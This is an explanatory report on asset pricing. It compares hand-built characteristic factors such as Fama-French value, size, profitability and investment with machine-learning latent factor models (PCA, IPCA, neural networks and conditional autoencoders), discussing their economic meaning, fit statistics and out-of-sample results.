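# Economic interpretability of machine-learning asset pricing models compared with characteristic-based factor models

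## What do the factors in a traditional model of stock returns mean?

Asset pricing studies why some assets earn more on average than others. Since the early 1990s, the standard tool for stocks has been the factor model, which explains the returns of thousands of companies using the returns of a handful of portfolios. Researchers first built these portfolios by hand from company attributes such as market value or the ratio of book value to price. More recently, they have trained neural networks and similar methods to construct the portfolios from a hundred or more attributes at once, and these models price stocks better in historical tests. Unlike hand-built factors, which have names such as "value" or "size", learned factors are described by long lists of weights. But the named factors have rather less economic meaning than their names suggest, which matters when judging whether the learned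 factors are comparably meaningful.

### The basic equation

The excess return on an asset is its return minus the risk-free interest rate, in practice the rate on a one-month US Treasury bill. A characteristic is an observable attribute of a company or its stock, such as market value, book-to-market ratio or past return. A factor is a return series, usually that of a portfolio, that moves many stocks together. The simplest factor model connects them with one line:

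r = α + β·f + ε

Here r is a stock's excess return in a given month, f is the factor's return in the same month, and ε is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to f. The loading, or beta, measures how strongly the stock responds to the factor. If beta is 1.2, a month in which the factor gains 1% tends to add 1.2% to the stock's return. Averaging both sides over many months gives E[r] = α + β·E[f]. The average factor return E[f] is the risk premium, the reward investors earn for each unit of beta. Alpha is the pricing error, the part of the average return that the factor does not explain. A model with several factors has a beta for each one. It prices a set of stocks well if their alphas are all close to zero.

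Theorists often start instead from the stochastic discount factor (SDF), a random variable m whose product with any excess return r averages to zero, so E[m·r] = 0. The SDF is high in states where a payoff is worth most, which in textbook models are the states where people have had to cut their consumption. Rearranging the condition gives E[r] = −Cov(m, r)/E[m], so investors will hold an asset that does badly when m is high only if its average excess return is positive.

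A factor model is a guess about the SDF, m. Suppose m = 1 − b·(f − E[f]) for some number b. Then E[r] = b·Cov(f, r), which equals β·b·Var(f). Applying the same formula to the factor itself gives E[f] = b·Var(f). Substituting this into the first formula gives E[r] = β·E[f], with no alpha. Finding factors that price everything and finding the SDF are therefore the same problem. The algebra holds regardless of why the factor earns a premium.

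This report often uses the Sharpe ratio, which is the average of a portfolio's excess returns divided by their standard deviation, annualised here. It measures how much reward a portfolio has earned relative to how much its returns vary.

### A value factor from six stocks

"Value" is the old idea of buying companies whose market price is low relative to their book value. The six invented companies below are ranked by book-to-market ratio.

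| Stock | Market value ($m) | Book value ($m) | Book-to-market | Return next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 120 | 1.20 | 3.0% |
| Birch | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 1.5% |
| Cedar | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 2.0% |
| Dogwood | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| Elm | 150 | 30 | 0.20 | −1.0% |
| Fir | 4,000 | 400 | 0.10 | 1.0% |

The value factor is the return from buying the top third of stocks (Alder and Birch) and selling short the bottom third (Elm and Fir). With equal amounts in each stock, the bought stocks return 2.25% and the shorted stocks return zero, so the factor for the month is 2.25%. Weighting the stocks by market value lowers it to 0.71%, because most of the weight on each side then goes to the larger company, Birch or Fir.

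Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, whose versions of these factors became standard, deal with this by also sorting stocks on size. In the example, Alder, Cedar and Elm are small and the other three are big, which gives six portfolios of one stock each. Their value factor, HML ("high minus low"), is the average return of the small-value and big-value portfolios minus the average return of the small-growth and big-growth portfolios, where "growth" means low book-to-market. HML is again 2.25%. Their size factor, SMB ("small minus big"), is the average return of the three small portfolios minus the average return of the three big ones, or 0.17%.

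The real procedure differs mainly in scale. In *Multifactor Explanations of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, Fama and French (1996) sort stocks every June. They divide small stocks from big ones at the median market value on the New York Stock Exchange, and divide stocks into low, medium and high book-to-market groups at that exchange's 30th and 70th percentiles. Book value comes from the fiscal year that ended in the previous calendar year, so the accounts are at least six months old. They weight stocks by market value within each of the six portfolios and hold the portfolios until the following June.

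Constructing the factor this way does not require measuring risk. A company's loading on the factor is also distinct from its characteristic. A company with an ordinary book-to-market ratio can have a high HML beta if its stock happens to rise and fall with those of the cheap companies.

### The standard models

The older capital asset pricing model (CAPM) had a single factor, the excess return on the whole market. Fama and French (1993), in *Common risk factors in the returns on stocks and bonds*, added size and book-to-market factors to form the three-factor model. On 25 portfolios sorted by size and book-to-market, with data from 1963 to 1993, the average absolute alpha was about 0.09% a month. A statistical test still rejected the model, largely because the smallest growth stocks earned 0.45% a month less than it predicted. The model did better on portfolios sorted by earnings-to-price,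 cash flow-to-price, sales growth and long-term past returns, where the alphas were mostly close to zero. It failed to explain momentum, the tendency of stocks that did well over the past year to keep doing well.

In 2015 the model grew to five factors. RMW ("robust minus weak") buys companies with high operating profitability and sells those with low profitability. CMA ("conservative minus aggressive") buys companies whose total assets are growing slowly and sells those whose assets are growing fast. SMB in this version is an average over three size sorts, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Description of Fama/French 5 Factors (2x3)*.

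The momentum factor, which Mark Carhart added to the three-factor model in 1997, is built by sorting stocks on their return over the past year, excluding the most recent month. The Tuck School of Business version re-forms its portfolios every month instead of every June.

The main rival is the q-factor model of Hou, Xue and Zhang, which has no value factor. Its factors are the market, size, investment and return on equity, and each of the last three is the difference in returns between two portfolios (Swedroe, *Battle Of New Factor Models*). *An Augmented q-Factor Model with Expected Growth* (Hou, Mo and colleagues, 2021) later added a factor for expected growth in investment.

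The returns below, for 1973 to 2021, come from *Selecting and Testing Asset Pricing Models* (2026).

| Factor | Buys, minus what it sells | Model | Average monthly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | All stocks, minus Treasury bills | All | 0.62% | 0.47 |
| SMB (size) | Small, minus big | Three- and five-factor | 0.19% | 0.22 |
| HML (value) | High book-to-market, minus low | Three- and five-factor | 0.28% | 0.32 |
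| RMW (profitability) | Robust, minus weak | Five-factor | 0.29% | 0.44 |
| CMA (investment) | Conservative, minus aggressive | Five-factor | 0.30% | 0.53 |
| Momentum | Past winners, minus losers | Carhart's addition | 0.61% | 0.48 |
| Investment | Low investment, minus high | q-factor | 0.34% | 0.61 |
| Return on equity | High, minus low | q-factor | 0.53% | 0.69 |

HML's 0.28% a month is well below the 0.46% that Fama and French reported for 1963 to 1993. The two periods overlap by two decades, so value must have done considerably worse in the later years.

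### Four tests of economic meaning

Researchers who call a factor "economically meaningful" or "interpretable" may be making any of four claims, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

- **Naming:** the factor is tied to a characteristic that a person can name, such as book-to-market.
- **Spanning:** known factors span it. A regression of its returns on theirs leaves no alpha, so it earns nothing that they do not already account for.
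- **State:** it moves with the state of the economy or with investors' consumption, which is what the SDF would lead one to look for.
- **Theory:** an argument about how investors or companies behave explains why the factor earns a premium, and predicts the premium's sign.

A factor can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Researchers have scrutinized value more than any other hand-built factor except the market, so it is a fair example to apply the tests to.

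HML is easy to name because it is built by sorting stocks on book-to-market, and the same is true of every factor built by sorting on a characteristic. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022), Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann took up a deliberately silly idea from the economist Campbell Harvey and formed 3,160 long-short portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols. Each portfolio has a clear name, but the ones with impressive historical returns went on to earn roughly zero. A name describes what a factor holds but gives no reason to expect a premium. Latent factors, which researchers estimate from data without specifying them in advance, don't have even a clear name. In *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026), no single theme makes up more than about 13% of any of the three leading factors.

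Fama and French (2015), in *A five-factor asset pricing model*, found that the other factors in the model spanned their value factor, HML, making it redundant once they added factors for profitability (RMW) and investment (CMA). HML's loadings on the other four factors, chiefly RMW and CMA, explained its large average return over 1963 to 2013. They found this so striking that they warned it might be specific to their sample. A similar result for a machine-learned factor would reassure anyone who found that factor mysterious, because it would show that familiar factors explain its return. For value, the result suggests that the factor is less important than it had seemed, and the profitability and investment premia still need an explanation.

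In the annual returns Fama and French published for 1964 to 1993, the bad years for HML, the value factor, mostly did not coincide with the market's. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that HML earned its premium by losing money in hard times. The market returned less than Treasury bills in ten of those thirty years. HML made money in seven of the ten and averaged about 8.8% across them, compared with 6.3% for the whole period. In 1974, when the market's excess return was −35%, HML gained 11%. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had also pointed out that value's poor periods did not coincide with weak growth in national output.

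Fama and French accepted the fact but disputed what it implied. They suspected that the relevant state variable (their term for whatever investors want to insure against, beyond the market itself) is related to the fortunes of industries. Changes in technology and taste can ruin one industry and build up another with little effect on aggregate output. This is possible, but a risk that by its nature does not show up in the usual aggregates is very hard to test for. Their reply keeps the risk interpretation but gives up the most direct evidence that could have supported it.

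### Rival theories of the value premium

There are many theories of why value stocks earn higher returns, and they contradict each other. In the risk-based explanation, a high book-to-market ratio marks companies in relative distress, with persistently low earnings, and investors demand extra return for holding them. Fama and French suggested that even a diversified investor might care about this distress because of their job. Someone whose skills are tied to a struggling company may lose work if it gets worse, and so has a reason to avoid its stock. If many companies become distressed together, such workers avoid all distressed stocks, which lowers the stocks' prices and raises their expected returns. Fama and French offered this as a possible explanation, and acknowledged in the same paper, "We have not identified the two state variables of special hedging concern". They added that even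 if the variables were identified, they would still need to explain why exposure to them should earn a premium.

*Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) argued that value strategies earn high returns because they exploit the mistakes of the typical investor. In this account, investors expect companies with weak earnings growth to stay weak and glamorous ones to stay glamorous, so they underprice the former and overprice the latter. Value stocks then earn a premium as earnings growth returns to normal. Fama and French objected that the premium lasts at least five years, well after earnings growth has returned to normal. They also disputed the stronger claim that value profits are nearly riskless, noting that HML lost money in ten years out of thirty, as often as the market returned less than Treasury bills.

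Daniel and Titman (1996), in *Evidence on the Characteristics of Cross Sectional Variation in Stock Returns*, challenged the risk explanation using stocks whose characteristics and factor loadings do not match. If HML measures a risk, then a cheap stock that does not move with other cheap stocks should earn no value premium. They found evidence that the size and value premia come from the characteristics themselves rather than from co-movement with common factors.

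Investment-based theory, which underlies the q-factor model, explains expected returns through firms' investment decisions. A firm invests until its last project is only just worth the cost. For a given level of expected profits, a firm with a higher cost of capital finds fewer projects worthwhile and invests less, so low investment is a sign of a high discount rate and therefore a high expected return on the stock. By the same logic, a firm that expects high profits but invests little must face a high discount rate, so high profitability also goes with high returns once investment is held fixed. Value firms tend to invest little, so the theory implies that much of the value premium is an investment premium, which fits the spanning result. The theory clearly predicts whether each premium is positive or negative, and I think it does this best of the three. But it takes the cost of capital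 as given, and a manager responds to a high cost of capital in the same way whether investors demand compensation for risk or have underpriced the stock.

The five-factor model also can't show whether stock prices are rational. Fama and French motivated it with an accounting identity in which a stock's price equals its expected dividends discounted at its expected return. If expected profits and investment stay fixed, a lower price implies a higher expected return. They note that the predictions are the same whether the price is rational or irrational. A model's success at pricing returns doesn't show which it is either.

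The premium may also be a product of chance, because researchers who search the same data for decades will find patterns that are accidents of the sample. Against this, Fama and French cited a strong relation between book-to-market and returns among large US companies from 1941 to 1962, before their own data begin, and similar patterns in other countries.

### Hundreds of factors

The worry about accidents has grown as more predictors of returns have been published. *QRAFTI* (2026) describes hundreds of proposed predictors, many of which may be fragile once researchers correct for the number of tests run or subtract trading costs. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) lists earlier studies that covered 50, 97 and 452 factors. Hou, Xue and Zhang concluded that most anomalies fail to replicate, while *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that nearly all the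 published findings can be reproduced. Much of the difference seems to arise because Hou and his co-authors gave less weight to the very smallest stocks.

Chen and colleagues mechanically generated about 29,000 accounting ratios, with no economic reasoning, and selected those whose historical returns were statistically significant by the usual standard. After the original sample periods ended, these predictors kept 51% of their earlier returns on average, compared with 53% for predictors from academic journals.

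Investors, fund managers and banks still need an interpretation of the factors. An investor deciding whether to buy a factor wants to know if its premium will last. A premium that compensates for risk could persist indefinitely, while one that comes from other people's mistakes should shrink as they learn. A fund manager who held value stocks through 1980, when HML lost 24%, had to tell clients whether that was the risk they signed up for or a sign that the strategy had stopped working. Banks also answer to supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies on 17 April, replaced the guidance of 2011. It covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which would include a neural network that forecasts returns. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and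 sets no enforceable standards. It asks validators to assess a model's "conceptual soundness", but allows that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank could plausibly satisfy that passage with naming and spanning evidence alone.

Published explanations have been a poor guide to whether a premium will last. Chen and colleagues read the original papers behind 199 predictors and found that 18% attributed the returns to risk, 59% to mispricing, and 23% took no clear position. After the original sample, predictors with a risk explanation lost about 71% of their return, compared with about 42% for the rest. That difference is only marginally significant and rests on just 36 risk-based predictors, so it is too weak to justify treating a risk explanation as a bad sign. The evidence that the risk-based predictors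 decayed is statistically much stronger, and it poses a problem for the risk theories. Investors who learned from a journal that some stocks were riskier than they had thought should have sold them, which would have raised the premium.

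## How do neural networks and autoencoders replace hand-built factors?

To build a value factor by hand, a researcher chooses which characteristic to sort stocks on and how to turn the sorted stocks into a portfolio. Latent factor models replace these choices with estimates from data. The simplest, principal components, uses only returns. Later models add characteristics, first through a linear formula and then through a neural network. The more flexible models mostly price stocks better, but each step leaves less for a reader to look up in a table of coefficients.

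Researchers compare these models with two measures of fit. Total R² is the share of the variation in stock returns that a model explains once the month's factor returns are known:

Total R² = 1 − Σ(r − β·f)² / Σr²

Predictive R² replaces f with the average past factor return, so it measures how well the loadings alone forecast returns. Forecasting a zero return for every stock gives an R² of zero, so a negative R² means the model forecasts less accurately than that. For individual stocks, monthly predictive R² rarely reaches 1%, because nearly all of a month's return comes from news.

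### Principal components: factors from returns alone

Principal components analysis (PCA) looks for the portfolio whose return, multiplied by one fixed loading per stock, comes closest to reproducing the returns of all the stocks. A second portfolio does the same for whatever the first leaves unexplained, and so on up to a chosen number K. In symbols, PCA picks β and f to minimise

Σ‖r_t − β·f_t‖²

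where r_t lists every stock's excess return in month t, and β is a table with a row for each stock and a column for each factor. The solution comes from the first K eigenvectors of the matrix of average products of returns, which are the directions in which stocks move together most.

The fitted model gives each stock's loading on each factor and its weight in that factor, but it doesn't link either to the stock's characteristics. *The Fundamental Structure of Risk* (2026) describes factors of this kind as purely statistical constructs. The loadings also stay fixed, so a company that grew from tiny to enormous over thirty years has the same loadings throughout. A newly listed company has no loadings because it has no past returns.

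Kelly, Pruitt and Su (2019), in *Characteristics are covariances*, fitted five principal components to the returns of more than 11,000 companies between 1962 and 2014. The total R² was 31.5%, compared with 21.9% for the Fama–French five-factor model, but the predictive R² was negative. PCA finds the factors that explain the most variation in returns, and differences in average returns account for almost none of the variation in monthly returns. PCA did better on 37 portfolios weighted by characteristics, where its predictive R² was 2.20%, slightly above the Fama–French model's 2.06%. These portfolios keep roughly the same characteristics from year to year, so fixed loadings suit them much better than they suit individual companies.

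### Loadings as a formula in characteristics

Instrumented principal component analysis (IPCA), which Kelly, Pruitt and Su introduced, keeps latent factors but makes each loading a linear function of the stock's current characteristics:

r_{i,t+1} = β_{i,t}·f_{t+1} + ε_{i,t+1}, with β_{i,t} = x_{i,t}·Γ

Here x_{i,t} lists the characteristics of stock i in month t, and Γ (gamma) is a table with a row for each characteristic and a column for each factor. With 36 characteristics, a constant and five factors, Γ holds 185 numbers, which are the same for all stocks and months. Including the monthly factor returns, the model estimates 3,180 numbers, compared with 57,260 for a Fama–French five-factor model with separate loadings for each company.

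Neither Γ nor the factors are known at the start, so the estimation alternates between them:

1. Start from a guess for Γ and use it to compute every stock's loadings.
2. In each month, regress the stocks' returns on those loadings. The coefficients are that month's factor returns.
3. Holding the factor returns fixed, regress stock returns on the characteristics multiplied by the factor returns. The coefficients are the new Γ.
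4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing, which takes seconds.

IPCA calculates its factors using only the returns of 37 portfolios and a record of how the characteristics overlap. Each portfolio weights stocks by one characteristic, except the one for the constant, which weights them equally. Each IPCA factor is therefore a portfolio of these portfolios, and HML could be thought of as a special case with nearly all its weight on one of them.

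Each entry in Γ is easy to read on its own. Kelly and colleagues rank stocks on each characteristic every month and rescale the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5, so an entry of 0.6 means that moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises the loading by 0.6. In the first factor's column, the entries for total book assets and market value dominate, with opposite signs. Companies with large assets relative to their market value load heavily on this factor, so it resembles a value factor. Yet its correlation with HML is only 17%, and the row for the book-to-market ratio itself is close to zero for all five factors, because the separate entries for assets and market value already capture its effect. A small entry in Γ therefore does not show that a characteristic is irrelevant. The columns also depend on a statistical convention, since a different mix of the same factors would fit equally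 well.

On individual stocks, the five-factor version of IPCA had a total R² of 18.6% and a predictive R² of 0.69%, or 0.60% out of sample. The Fama–French five-factor model had a predictive R² of 0.29%, which rose to 0.38% when Kelly and colleagues let its loadings depend on characteristics too. Letting loadings vary accounts for about a fifth of IPCA's advantage in forecasting, and the rest comes from replacing the factors.

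### Do characteristics also enter the intercept?

A characteristic might forecast returns because it measures a stock's loading on some factor, or it might forecast returns that no factor accounts for. IPCA distinguishes between these by modeling alpha as α_{i,t} = x_{i,t}·Γ_α and testing whether every entry of Γ_α is zero. The test statistic is the sum of the squared entries. To judge whether it is large, Kelly and colleagues simulate 1,000 data sets in which characteristics matter only through loadings. They create each one by keeping the fitted factor part of the returns and reshuffling the residuals, then re-estimate the model on it. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the real one.

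| Factors | Predictive R², no intercept | Predictive R², with intercept | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35% | 0.76% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 0.75% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0.41% | 0.75% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.42% | 0.74% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.69% | 0.74% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.68% | 0.72% | 52.1% |

The intercept accounts for more than half of the predictability in the one-factor model but almost none in the five-factor model. Kelly and colleagues conclude that characteristics predict returns because they reveal exposure to common factors. For five factors, this conclusion relies on a 1% significance threshold. At the more usual 5%, the test rejects the five-factor model and accepts only the six-factor model.

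The number of factors needed was also different in a working-paper version a year earlier, *Characteristics Are Covariances*, in which Kelly, Pruitt and Su (2018) found the intercept insignificant with as few as two factors. That version listed eight characteristics as significant, without book-to-market or earnings-to-price, whereas the published one lists ten and includes value measures. The broad finding survived the revision, but the answers to how many risks there are and whether value is one of them changed.

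There are two further reasons for caution. First, the estimator attributes as much of the average return as possible to the loadings and only the remainder to the intercept. Second, a portfolio that exploited only this remainder still had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.07 in the six-factor model, where the test did not detect an intercept. Kelly and colleagues fairly call that unattractive next to the 4.05 from combining the six factors, but the market's Sharpe ratio over the same period was 0.46. All these figures ignore trading costs.

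Hornuf and Fieberg (2020), in *Are Characteristics Covariances or Characteristics?*, found that IPCA loadings have no predictive power beyond that of the characteristics, and that a single factor is enough to describe risk. The first result is almost inevitable, because an IPCA loading is a weighted sum of characteristics. This also limits what the intercept test can establish. Two companies with identical characteristics always receive identical loadings, so IPCA cannot be used to repeat the experiment of Daniel and Titman, who needed stocks with similar characteristics but different loadings. The intercept test checks only whether the combinations of characteristics that forecast returns are also the ones that make stocks move together. Passing it is still a significant result, because the model is allowed only five or six combinations out of 37 dimensions.

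### A network that forecasts returns

Many machine-learning models leave factors out and forecast each stock's return directly from its characteristics:

r_{i,t+1} = g(x_{i,t}) + ε_{i,t+1}

The standard approach, as Ye, Goswami and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Factor Models to Deep Learning*, is to choose the function g that minimises the squared forecast errors over all stocks and months. In a feed-forward neural network, g is a chain of layers. Each layer contains several units, or neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed "activation" function:

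h⁽ˡ⁾ = a(b + W·h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), starting from h⁽⁰⁾ = x

Training adjusts the weights W and constants b. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, a(y) = max(y, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This nonlinearity keeps multiple layers from reducing to a single linear formula, so the effect of one characteristic can differ between small and large companies, or vanish beyond some point.

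This flexibility is risky when the data are mostly noise. *Machine Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (Gu, 2021), a dissertation whose main chapters are joint work with Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, compared methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks, testing them on the years 1987 to 2016. An ordinary regression on all the predictors had an out-of-sample R² of −3.46%, compared with 0.16% for a regression on just size, book-to-market and momentum.

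Neural networks can also overfit, and the methods researchers use to limit this are called regularisation. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero. Early stopping ends training once errors begin to rise on a separate validation sample, even if the fit to the training data is still improving. Because training from different random starting points can produce different networks, researchers also train several and average their output.

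With these precautions, a network with three hidden layers reached an R² of 0.40%. A portfolio weighted by market value that bought the tenth of stocks with the network's highest forecasts and sold the tenth with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.20, or 1.35 with four layers. The same strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61 when it used forecasts from the three-characteristic regression.

The network outputs one return forecast per stock, which does not separate alpha from compensation for factor loadings. A forecast of 1% a month could reflect a loading of 2 on a factor with a 0.5% premium and no alpha, or an alpha of 1% and no loadings. Training depends only on the total, so it cannot distinguish between these cases. The network also does not model which stocks rise and fall together. An investor can form a portfolio from the forecasts and call its return a factor, but the training does not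 ensure that other stocks move with it. Gu therefore does not count these networks as asset pricing models.

### The conditional autoencoder

*Autoencoder Asset Pricing Models* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2019) puts a neural network inside a factor model. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. With one hidden layer and no activation function, it finds the same factors as PCA, a result known since the 1980s. Like PCA, a standard autoencoder for stocks uses only returns. The paper's conditional version adds stock characteristics by running two networks side by side.

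The first network turns each stock's characteristics into K loadings:

h⁽⁰⁾ = x_{i,t−1}, then h⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, b + W·h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each hidden layer, then β_{i,t−1} = b + W·h⁽ᴸ⁾

The second turns portfolio returns into K factors. It could in principle start from the returns of individual stocks, but that would require weights for 30,000 companies with only 720 months of data. Gu and colleagues instead regress each month's stock returns on the previous month's characteristics, which gives a list of portfolio returns p_t. Each entry behaves roughly like a long-short portfolio sorted on one characteristic. The factors are linear combinations of these portfolios:

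p_t = (X′X)⁻¹X′r_t and f_t = c + V·p_t

where X stacks the characteristics of all the stocks. The product of the two outputs is the model's reconstruction of the stock's return:

r_{i,t} = β_{i,t−1}·f_t + u_{i,t}

Training chooses all the weights together, so as to minimise the average squared reconstruction error plus the penalty on large weights:

(1/NT)·Σ(r_{i,t} − β_{i,t−1}·f_t)² + λ·Σ|θ|

Here θ stands for the weights and λ for the strength of the penalty. Each month's factors are computed from that month's returns, so the model describes returns after the fact. To forecast them, Gu and colleagues multiply the loadings by the factors' past average returns.

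They kept the factor side linear so that the factors would remain portfolios. A reader can still see from V how much of each characteristic portfolio goes into each factor. The loading side no longer has a table of coefficients. Without the hidden activation on that side, the model would be close to IPCA, and identical to it when the overlap between characteristics is constant over time.

### One stock through a small loading network

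Take Alder, the smallest and cheapest of the six invented companies from the value-factor example. Ranking the six companies and rescaling the ranks to lie between −1 and 1 gives Alder a size of −0.7 and a book-to-market of 0.7. Suppose that training has produced a network with two hidden neurons and one factor:

- Neuron 1 = max(0, book-to-market − size − 0.4) = max(0, 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4) = 1.0
- Neuron 2 = max(0, size + 0.2) = max(0, −0.5) = 0
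- Loading = 0.3 + 0.9 × neuron 1 + 0.5 × neuron 2 = 1.2

Suppose also that the factor network puts a weight of 0.8 on the value portfolio, which returned 2.25%, and 0.16 on an equal holding of all six stocks, which returned 1.25%. The factor's return is then 2.0%, and the model reconstructs Alder's return as 1.2 × 2.0% = 2.4%. The actual return was 3.0%, so the error is 0.6 percentage points. Training would adjust the weights to reduce such errors across all stocks and months. If the factor had averaged 0.5% a month in the past, the model would have forecast a return of 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6% for Alder.

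If Alder's book-to-market falls from 0.7 to 0.5, neuron 1 falls to 0.8 and the loading drops from 1.2 to 1.02. Fir, the largest and most expensive company, has a size of 0.7 and a book-to-market of −0.7. Its first neuron is at zero and its loading is 0.75, and raising its book-to-market by 0.2 changes neither. In IPCA, a change of 0.2 in book-to-market would move both companies' loadings by the same amount, which could be read from Γ. In this network, the effect depends on the company's starting characteristics. The reason is easy to work out with two neurons, but the real networks have up to 56 hidden neurons and 94 characteristics, so researchers use the importance scores covered in the next section.

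### How well the autoencoder prices stocks

The data ran from March 1957 to December 2016 and covered about 6,200 stocks in an average month, including very low-priced and financial stocks. The first 18 years were for training, the next 12 for choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty, and the last 30 for testing, with a refit every year. All results below are out of sample and for models with five factors. The "linear" autoencoder has no hidden layer with an activation function, and the "nonlinear" one has two, with 32 and 16 neurons.

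| Model | Total R² | Predictive R² | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, value weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama–French five-factor | −2.3% | Below zero | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Principal components | 4.2% | Below zero | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| IPCA | 14.3% | 0.31% | 2.31 | 1.05 |
| Autoencoder, linear | 12.5% | 0.27% | 2.10 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder, nonlinear | 13.6% | 0.57% | 2.68 | 1.45 |

The Sharpe ratios, which don't account for trading costs, are for portfolios that buy the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and sell the 10% with the lowest. They are much higher when the portfolios weight every stock equally, so a good part of the profit came from small companies, which are expensive to trade.

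The comparison puts the Fama-French model at an unnecessary disadvantage. It gave each company a fixed loading, re-estimated once a year, instead of the characteristic-based loadings that had improved the model's forecasts in the IPCA study. Gu acknowledges that the fixed loadings are a large part of why the model did so badly on individual stocks. It performed respectably on the characteristic portfolios, with a total R² of 71.1%, compared with 88.2% for the nonlinear autoencoder. IPCA is the more informative benchmark. The autoencoder nearly doubled IPCA's predictive R² but explained slightly less of the month-to-month movement in returns.

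That combination is a little odd, because a network that measured risk exposures more accurately should explain co-movement better as well as average returns. Gu tested the models on simulated returns from three factors whose true loadings were nonlinear. The nonlinear autoencoder beat IPCA on both measures, with a total R² of 30.9% against 11.9% and a predictive R² of 2.73% against 0.81%. In the real data, however, nonlinearity doubled the autoencoder's predictive R² but raised its total R² by only about one percentage point. So the hidden layers mostly helped predict which stocks earn more, and did much less to explain which stocks move together.

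The loading function seems to carry over to companies the model wasn't trained on. In a test that isn't possible with PCA, Gu split the stocks by whether their identification numbers were odd or even, trained the model on one half and tested it on the other. The predictive R² was 0.49% and 0.52% in the two cross-tests, about the same as when training and testing used the same half.

### The missing intercept

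The autoencoder's return equation has no alpha, which Gu and colleagues describe as imposing the economic restriction of no-arbitrage. But the absence of arbitrage guarantees only that some SDF prices every asset. The model also assumes that five particular portfolios are enough to build that SDF, and the data can contradict this assumption. A non-zero alpha could simply mean that the model needs another factor.

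A model without an intercept can still have pricing errors. It has to explain average returns through loadings, and whatever it can't explain shows up as residuals with a nonzero average. Gu checked this on 95 characteristic portfolios by counting alphas with a t-statistic above 3. The Fama–French five-factor model left 37 such alphas, PCA 27, the linear autoencoder 20 and the nonlinear autoencoder 8. The nonlinear autoencoder's 8 alphas were all below 0.07% a month. The comparison leaves out IPCA, the autoencoder's closest rival, so we can't tell from it which of the two prices these portfolios better.

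The best pure prediction network, which was free to use alpha, had an R² of 0.40% on the same stocks. The autoencoder, which could predict returns only through factor loadings, reached 0.58% with six factors. Gu takes this to mean that characteristics predict returns because they stand in for exposure to risks that investors are paid to bear. The result is good evidence that the restriction doesn't make forecasts worse, but weaker evidence that risk explains the returns. As in IPCA, the loadings are functions of the characteristics, and a flexible enough function can reproduce a pattern in average returns whatever its cause.

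In the more recent *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer*, Fu, Kong and colleagues (2026) drop the restriction. They first forecast returns with a network that also draws on other companies' characteristics. They then estimate loadings from the co-movement of the forecast errors, and split the forecast into the part that lines up with those loadings and the remainder, which they call mispricing. Their mispricing portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 after trading costs, compared with at most 0.67 for IPCA. If the true intercept were zero, this portfolio should earn nothing, although here too a missing factor would also produce a positive return.

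### Results since 2016

Gu's dissertation extends the test to 2017–2020. The total R² of the five-factor nonlinear autoencoder rose to 15.7%, the same as IPCA's. Its predictive R² fell from 0.57% to 0.19%, and its value-weighted Sharpe ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.46, compared with 0.83 for IPCA. The pure prediction networks did worse, with value-weighted Sharpe ratios between −0.23 and 0.29. Gu remarks that investors would apparently have done best by buying and holding the market.

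A Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5, so the order of the models means little. The autoencoder's Sharpe ratio fell by about twice that much, which is harder to dismiss. The split between the two R² measures shows that the factors still described how stocks move together. The link between loadings and average returns weakened, which can happen when premia shrink but the factor structure persists.

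Adding factors does not by itself improve fit. *An Information Bottleneck Asset Pricing Model* (Sun, 2025) repeats the comparison on data up to January 2021 with as many as 24 factors. The total R² of an autoencoder with one hidden layer fell from 13.4% with six factors to 7.6% with 24, and IPCA's fell from 13.7% to 8.2%. Penalizing information in the loadings that is irrelevant to returns kept the autoencoder's R² at 13.5% with 24 factors. *Scaling Conditional Autoencoders for Portfolio Optimization via Uncertainty-Aware Factor Selection* (2025) instead forecasts each latent factor's return and keeps the factors with the least uncertain forecasts. That may suit an investor, but selecting factors for predictability gives no more insight into what they are.

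*PanelGP* (Ruglioni and Filipovic, 2026) provides the cleanest recent evidence on whether loadings need to be nonlinear. It replaces the neural network with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves of unknown shape, and so can switch between linear and nonlinear loadings without changing the rest of the estimator. The data covered S&P 500 companies from 1995 to 2024, which excludes tiny stocks. Nonlinear loadings ranked stocks by future return better than linear ones, and the improvement remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The financial gain was less certain. With yearly re-estimation, the best combination of the model's factors had a Sharpe ratio of 1.90, compared with 1.74 for IPCA with an intercept, but the difference was not statistically significant.

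## What do variable-importance measures reveal about a model?

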